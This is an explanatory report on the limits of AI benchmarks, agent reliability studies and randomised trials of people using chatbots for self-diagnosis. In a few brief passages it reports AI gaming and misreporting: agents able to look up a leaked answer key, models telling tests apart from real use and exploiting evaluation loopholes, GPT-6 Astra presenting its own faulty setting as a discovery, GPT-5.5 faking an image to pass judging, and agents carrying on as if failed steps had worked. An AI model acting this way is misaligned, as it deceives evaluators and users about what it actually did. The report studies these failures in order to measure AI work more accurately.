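The name alone didn't reveal any answers, but an agent could use it to search for them. The team removed the answers from the files, disguised the locations and blocked the common sites that host GAIA. Before these changes, an agent could get credit for a correct answer by either solving the problem or finding the answer key. Such leaks may matter more with newer models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

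A benchmark's questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Developers train language models on text from the web, and the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from the public history of software projects, where anyone can read the solutions. A model that has memorized a solution can pass even if it could not fix a similar bug in a company's private code. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite documented cases of contamination involving GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. They add that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data.

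One way to check for contamination is to repeat a test with newer material. Epoch's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that the models already knew a lot about, and then its 2026 sequel. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel. If it had relied entirely on remembered advice about the first game, it should have struggled with the second. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the sequel is easier at that setting. The best human players win an estimated 95% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 85% in the original.

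### Tests that don't represent the skill

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and no leaked questions and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of primary-school word problems, and an answer is marked right if it matches the key exactly. A high score shows that a model can solve such problems, but concluding that it can also reason about a mortgage requires further argument.

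Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers give evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of these papers offered any such evidence. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. In 16% of the papers, results were compared using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a model's lead was due to chance.

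Some of the mismatch comes from choosing questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks used only questions that were easy to obtain, and 38% used human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles the awkward numbers in real accounts.

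When two of the reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out newer benchmarks built from paid work.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Automatic marking is quick, but it checks only what its designers anticipated. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares it with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into an open-source project. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each solution.

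The maintainers also reviewed 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time they accepted only 68%. To adjust for this inconsistency among human reviewers, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose work the maintainers accepted on 34% of the problems would therefore score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

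Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original problem. The gap was about as large when METR counted any solution at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so it didn't depend much on maintainers being fussy. Failed solutions were rarely valid. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem.

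METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also has several successors. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually require, so the review was lenient in that respect.

Automatic tests can miss faults more serious than untidy code. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that found security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of the programs written by code generators with high benchmark scores. A test that runs a program and checks its output won't reveal that an attacker could break into the program.

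### Scores on complete pieces of work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned through the website Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the index, puts the median time a professional took at 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they consider its work at least as good.

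In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, meaning its work matched or beat a professional's on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose first results came out in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best model still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

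Some of the improvement came from better set-ups. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Earlier agents had weaker set-ups, so the figures don't measure how much the models themselves improved. This may not matter to a client, who gets the whole system.

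The index also casts doubt on applying METR's time horizons outside software, because the models' success rate on freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. The models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finished in minutes some programming jobs that take people a long time.

Epoch ran a similar test using its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models got one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Epoch's researchers graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

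Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in, so a score of 65% did not mean that a model had finished 65% of the tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Even if the rest of the report was excellent, someone would have had to notice this mistake before publishing it.

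In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points more. If the tests were as small as in October, one or two tasks could account for much of that gap.

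A combined score can also hide differences in models' strengths that could reasonably lead a law firm and a software company to choose different models. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the previous versions of the two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, score 166 and 164 on the index. Astra had set a record in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The order can also reverse on other kinds of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, even though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

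### How a score becomes a headline

Esposito and Zhang point out that companies put benchmark scores in press releases and officials cite them in regulatory filings. Each time someone repeats a score, they may leave out some of the conditions attached to it.

In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, for example, human judges accepted about 35 of the 218 projects that Claude Fable 5 attempted before American export controls interrupted the test, and 15 of the 240 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted. The Center for AI Safety reported these as automation rates of 16.1% and 6.3%. 新智元 concluded from these rates, in a headline, that Fable 5 was 2.5 times as good as GPT-5.5 at earning money automatically.

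The 2.5 ratio is correct, but nobody had paid either model. The projects also varied in price, so completing 2.5 times as many acceptably might bring in much more or much less than 2.5 times the income. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5. A freelancer who satisfied only one client in six would also soon struggle to find work. The article mentioned in its introduction, but not in its headline, that Fable 5 still could not complete over 80% of the projects acceptably.

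Headlines can also make AI look worse. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) is about a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covering more than 50 industries. According to its full headline, AI models "score below 25% on job tasks", which readers could easily take to mean that AI can do less than a quarter of people's jobs. But this percentage may be the share of tasks that a model completed or its average mark for partly completed ones. The difference is large. A score of 65% on Epoch's test came with no acceptable work, whereas 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index represents about 38 finished projects. Comparing AI with "human level" also requires knowing what people would score on the same tasks, which the headline doesn't include.

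Some of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use questions from medical licensing exams. People can easily mistake a pass for proof that the model is as good as a doctor, which is an even bigger leap. A medical graduate who passes has also spent years examining patients, whereas a language model may have the knowledge without the skills that usually come with it in people. An exam question also supplies the relevant facts, while a doctor often has to get them from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter.

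### When a score is too low

Benchmarks can also understate how well a system does in ordinary use. The simplest reason is that their makers look for hard questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 everyday bookkeeping questions. If a researcher who wants a challenging test keeps the 50 it got wrong and adds 50 it got right, the model will score 50% on the new test, though it answers 95% of everyday questions correctly.

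There is a good reason to choose questions like this. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the value of a question for telling the best AI systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, can't separate them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. As models improve, benchmark makers have to keep replacing easy questions with harder ones. The resulting score is good for ranking models and poor as an estimate of how often they will fail on a typical day.

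Epoch's test has this bias too, because its reported average leaves out a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed the task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

A poor set-up or strict formatting rules can also lower scores. The audit that revealed the leaked GAIA answers also found that Princeton's agents had been failing every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, so a model may lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format.

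### What benchmarks are good for

Better tests cost more to run. At Fable 5's limit of $150 per project, running all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $36,000, not including the judges' pay. A computer can mark all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified without human help, which makes it practical to compare many models on the same tasks and to notice quickly when one improves.

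Such comparisons can be sound even if the scores are too high or too low. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for its index and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of earlier models. On newer models, the automatic judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. One reason is that checking the work properly takes the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the malformed 3D model behind it. Even so, the automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its scores would have been useful for deciding which model to try first, but badly misleading about how much work to hand over.

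A faulty answer key affects old and new models alike, but contamination can make scores appear to improve over time, because newer models have had more chance to see the questions in training. METR also found that models' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly when human maintainers judged the work than when automatic tests did. This is weak evidence, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

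A company choosing an AI model to read invoices can use published scores to narrow dozens of models to two or three, then try those on its own invoices.

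## Tests that run the same task many times

If the company tests a tool once on each invoice, it will learn how often the tool is right, but not whether it would read the same invoice correctly tomorrow. The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is the most detailed attempt to measure this for AI agents. The researchers gave agents the same tasks repeatedly, sometimes with changed wording or simulated technical faults.

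### How the Princeton study worked

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Even the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The agents answered 165 GAIA questions and did the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known grading errors. In a τ-bench task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and may change a booking or issue a refund. It passes if the airline's database is correct at the end.

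Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In other runs, the researchers changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- The test software introduced faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools.
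- The tools returned the same information in a different format, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. They calculated twelve metrics from all this data and grouped them into four dimensions.

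| Dimension | What it measures | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How alike the five runs are | Average of three scores, for the outcome, the actions taken and the resources used |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when conditions change | Accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1 and averaged over wording, faults and formats |
| Predictability | How well the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average squared gap between confidence (0 to 1) and result (0 or 1) |
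| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% would get an excellent score.

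### The consistency formula and its correction

The researchers score the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over all tasks. Their preprint used a different formula, which turned out to be wrong.

| Successes in five runs | First formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 |
| 4 | 0 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
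| 3 | 0 | (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 |

The formula treats successes and failures alike, so two successes score the same as three, one the same as four, and none the same as five.

The first formula for outcome consistency divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the version of variance meant for estimating a larger population from a sample, which for five runs is 5/4 × p(1 − p). Every task with both successes and failures therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's tracker. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint. With the corrected formula and some newer models, it ranges from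 0.55 to 0.87.

The corrected formula gives different scores to the two imaginary agents with 80% accuracy. Agent A, which always solves the same tasks, scores 1, while Agent B, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, would score about 0.49 on average over five runs.

### What the researchers found

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the two years of releases. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

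Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench, though newer Claude models were somewhat better. Discrimination improved a little on τ-bench and mostly stagnated or got worse on GAIA. On the tracker, the most accurate agent scores 0.54 for discrimination, which is little better than guessing.

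When requests were reworded, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, and the most accurate agents did not keep the largest share. Several models lost more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request does less damage when an agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On the open web, the agent might follow a completely different line of search.

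However, some of the rewordings may have changed the task. One GAIA question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The researchers' example of a rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent can skip two of the steps. If other rewordings left out something important, agents lost marks for mistakes that a person might also have made.

In the test of technical faults, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, but the test was gentler than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which would happen in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a service that was often down.

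Newer models broke fewer rules. The worst agent on the tracker broke at least one rule in 33% of tasks, and the best did so in 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Severe violations were rare among the leading models.

The agents also tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

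### Consistent failure and other problems with the scores

The least accurate agent is right 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than the 0.69 of an agent that is right 66.5% of the time. This is because the formula gives the same score for always failing as for always succeeding. Other tests have the same problem. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild electronic circuits, two models each got similar scores on both of their runs only because both scores were near zero.

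This can make a better model score worse. Suppose an old model fails a task five times out of five, and its successor succeeds four times out of five. Most users would prefer the successor, but the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Progress in reliability may therefore look slow partly because models have started to solve tasks they always used to fail. The same caution applies to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which reports that leading models' results became especially variable on long tasks. Those models still had the highest success rates, and a model that failed every long task would have shown no variation.

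The overall score is also easy to misread. It averages quantities as different as the order of an agent's actions, the cost of its runs and its response to typos, so it isn't a probability. The top score of 0.87 is neither the share of tasks that agent does correctly, which is 74.6%, nor its chance of repeating a success.

A rise in this score is also hard to compare with a rise in accuracy. Even the agent that fails five tasks out of six gets 0.69 overall, partly because it fails consistently and partly because it has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Most of the scale lies below that score, so better agents can't score much higher. Predictability also depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers wanted to separate reliability from capability. An agent that always claimed to be 100% sure, for example, would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

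A reviewer on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, praised the study but questioned the equal weights. A bank would probably care more about broken rules than about costs that vary, while a research assistant's users might not. The reviewer also asked whether some of the metrics rise and fall together, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. Another concern was that the study used one AI system to judge how much harm another had done, although nobody had fully established the judging system's reliability.

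Two benchmarks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. The researchers also used only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools and returns the results) for each benchmark. A commercial product built on the same model might be more reliable if it retries failed steps or asks for help. But many products use a temperature above zero, which could make their results vary more than those in the study.

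The individual metrics are more useful than the overall score. A company whose customers type in a hurry can look at the effect of rewording, and a company that plans to review only doubtful answers can look at discrimination.

### Would a good enough model make all this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy would be enough to make an agent reliable only if the agent became perfect, because it would then always succeed and could always be certain. They compare this with fairness, since a classifier that never makes mistakes treats every group equally, but one that makes some may not. Until agents are close to perfect, accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent's failures stay on the same tasks, where engineers can fix or avoid them, or change from run to run. It also doesn't measure how much worse the agent does when someone rephrases the questions.

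Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, an article about their preprint, that people might tolerate unpredictable errors from an agent that is right 99% of the time. They think agents that work alone when the stakes are high would have to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They also point out that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't believe the straight-line extension of their trend, which would give perfect reliability within three years.

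Their reply is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that reliability lags behind as models improve. Whether it does depends on the results of repeated tests, and several other groups have found large improvements.

### Evidence that stronger models are more consistent

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested successive models on software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. For each task that a model had solved at least twice, they measured the share of its runs that succeeded. This share was higher for newer models on five of six benchmarks.

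This result may not contradict the Princeton study, because the two groups measured different things. McFadyen and colleagues used a measure that ignores tasks a model always fails and rises when a model goes from solving a task in two of five runs to solving it in four. Under the Princeton formula, a model gets some credit for failing consistently. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers in each run, and in many runs told them whether an answer was right. Users can seldom do that, so the success rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

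*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agents that search for the root cause of a fault. The researchers gave each case three times to a weaker model called Luna and a stronger one called Sol. Sol was much more dependable. The share of cases solved on some runs but not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

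Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers, found the same pattern across 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*. Its 467 tasks involve repairing and completing requests between computer programs. Given five attempts at each task, the models solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of tasks at least once, but between 42.2% and 86.1% all five times. For the leading models, the share solved all five times was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average on a single run, compared with 26.3 points for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini.

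Retrying a task can make up for a cheap model's inconsistency only if its mistakes can be undone, and a wrong refund sent to a customer may not be reversible. The leading models' consistency may also depend on how easy the tasks were, since 18 of the 19 models passed 88% to 97% of the shorter tasks.

### Harder tasks and the newest models

Strong models are less consistent on harder tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts with the share it solves all four times. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 9 percentage points on simple tasks and 27 on compound ones.

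*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The team, from Microsoft and several universities, had agents deal with simulated customers and employees who made requests such as a refund, a changed booking or access to an application. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was 9 points behind Claude in its success rate across all runs, but 30 points behind in the share of tasks it solved every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated people, whose replies could differ between runs.

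On average, 80% of failures in this test involved an agent that did not recover after a tool call met an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked. This result is much less reassuring than the near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton study. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents in this test caused many of the errors themselves, for example by looking up the wrong record, so repeating the same call would not have helped.

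In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in October on 100 programming tasks, with five runs each. They work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, and they chose the tasks to be hard for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, including partial credit. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once (47, against 36 for Astra), but Astra fully solved more tasks in all five runs (15, against 9). A user who can check several attempts might reasonably prefer Opus 5.5, while one who has only a single attempt might prefer Astra.

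The last column of the table gives the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it never failed. It counts only successes, so a model gets no credit for failing a task every time.

| Test | Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved every time | Successes on tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
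| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| Programming tasks, 5 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% | 64% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% | 34% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 1% | 12% |

The two tests aren't directly comparable, because it is harder to succeed 20 times in a row than five. But within each test, models with fairly similar success rates differ greatly in how consistently they complete the same task. If someone sees Claude Opus 5 complete one of the business tasks, there is a 71% chance that it is a task the model completed all 20 times, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3.

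In other tests, agents also often failed to repeat a success. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests programming agents, of the tasks that models solved at least once, they typically solved between a third and a half in all three runs.

### How much a benchmark score changes between runs

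Averaging over a whole benchmark cancels out some of the variation on individual tasks, but not all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and scores varied even at temperature zero. The runs usually diverged early, and small differences then led to different solutions. If a developer runs a benchmark once and reports an improvement of two or three points, that improvement may be due to chance alone.

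Vrdoljak and colleagues write that rerunning the agents "barely moves the scores", but the margins they give, between 0.4 and 1.9 points either way, are for an average of five runs. For a single run, the margins would be about 2.2 times as wide, or between 1 and 4 points, which is roughly in line with the larger study.

Of the seven models in that test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the overall score that varied least from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied most. Its good and bad runs happened to balance out over the 100 tasks, so the steady overall score doesn't mean a programmer can rely on it for any one task.

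## Randomised trials of people working with AI

A *randomised trial* can measure how AI affects the people who use it, whereas the tests described so far mostly measure how a model performs alone or with simulated customers. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the groups start out similar and a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. A benchmark has no such comparison group. A chatbot that answers 95% of medical questions correctly on a benchmark may still help its users no more than a search engine would.

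### The Oxford trial of self-diagnosis

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

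The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, saying what the patient should do and which conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers in total. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

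| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from two news reports, Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at deciding what to do. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

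The models' scores for naming a condition slightly overstate their ability. The models were given the whole scenario as the doctors had written it, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named several had more chances to be right. The models were much weaker at recommending a course of action, so even participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

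### Where the right answers got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. When a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, participants named one in their final answer at most about half the time.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the chatbot's questions. A doctor would normally ask for these details.

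The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One told its British user to call an incomplete American phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

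Finally, participants were poor at choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on that list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is the discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured with exam and trivia questions. One participant trusted a chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

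### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers then tried to predict these results without human participants. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions with a pass mark of about 60%. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

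Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real users would do. In 300 conversations, the researchers had a language model play the patient and ask the chatbot for help. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more often than real users did. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Each comparison with real users covers only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and a moderate link between simulated and real results remains possible. But the result is a reason for caution about any benchmark with simulated users, including the customer-service tests of agents.

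None of the trial's participants was ill. Someone with a real headache can notice whether their neck is stiff, while a participant knows only what is on the page. A real patient may also be more frightened or try harder than a volunteer paid £2.25. Real users could therefore do better or worse than the participants.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and the models were old by the time the journal published the results in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine, but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers respond to the objection that their models were out of date by citing studies of newer systems, which they say suggest the same problems remain.

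One such study tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The study used written cases without users, so it didn't measure how much accuracy people lose in conversation. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some of these apparent failures to the way the test presents its cases.

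Developers have worked on the problem of missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Google prototypes, one of which was instructed to ask between four and ten clarifying questions before it answered. The researchers interviewed 33 people about using the prototypes, enough to inform the design but too few to measure accuracy. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a much larger trial, which offered 5,960 American adults an AI tool for preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used a structured version felt better prepared than those who used a plain chatbot, and independent clinicians rated the structured version's conversations as more comprehensive. However, both groups used AI, and people can feel prepared and still make the wrong decision.

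The trial most similar to the Oxford one took place in China and finished in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered it as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It had 6,360 participants and compared people using the DeepSeek chatbot with people using a search engine. Its results don't seem to have appeared yet, so it is still uncertain whether the gap has narrowed for the general public.

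There is more evidence about doctors, and it is more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 made no significant difference to how well physicians diagnosed written cases, although it did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the trials that followed. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In another (Everett and colleagues, 2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. Physicians therefore seem to gain more from AI than in the first trial, but don't yet add much to it on written cases. Some of the improvement may come from better ways of working with AI rather than better models.

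Less experienced people can gain a great deal from working with AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students lacked the specialist knowledge that the model supplied, but they probably knew enough to describe a case properly and recognise a plausible answer, whereas many of the Oxford participants could do neither.

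### Doctors who receive wrong advice

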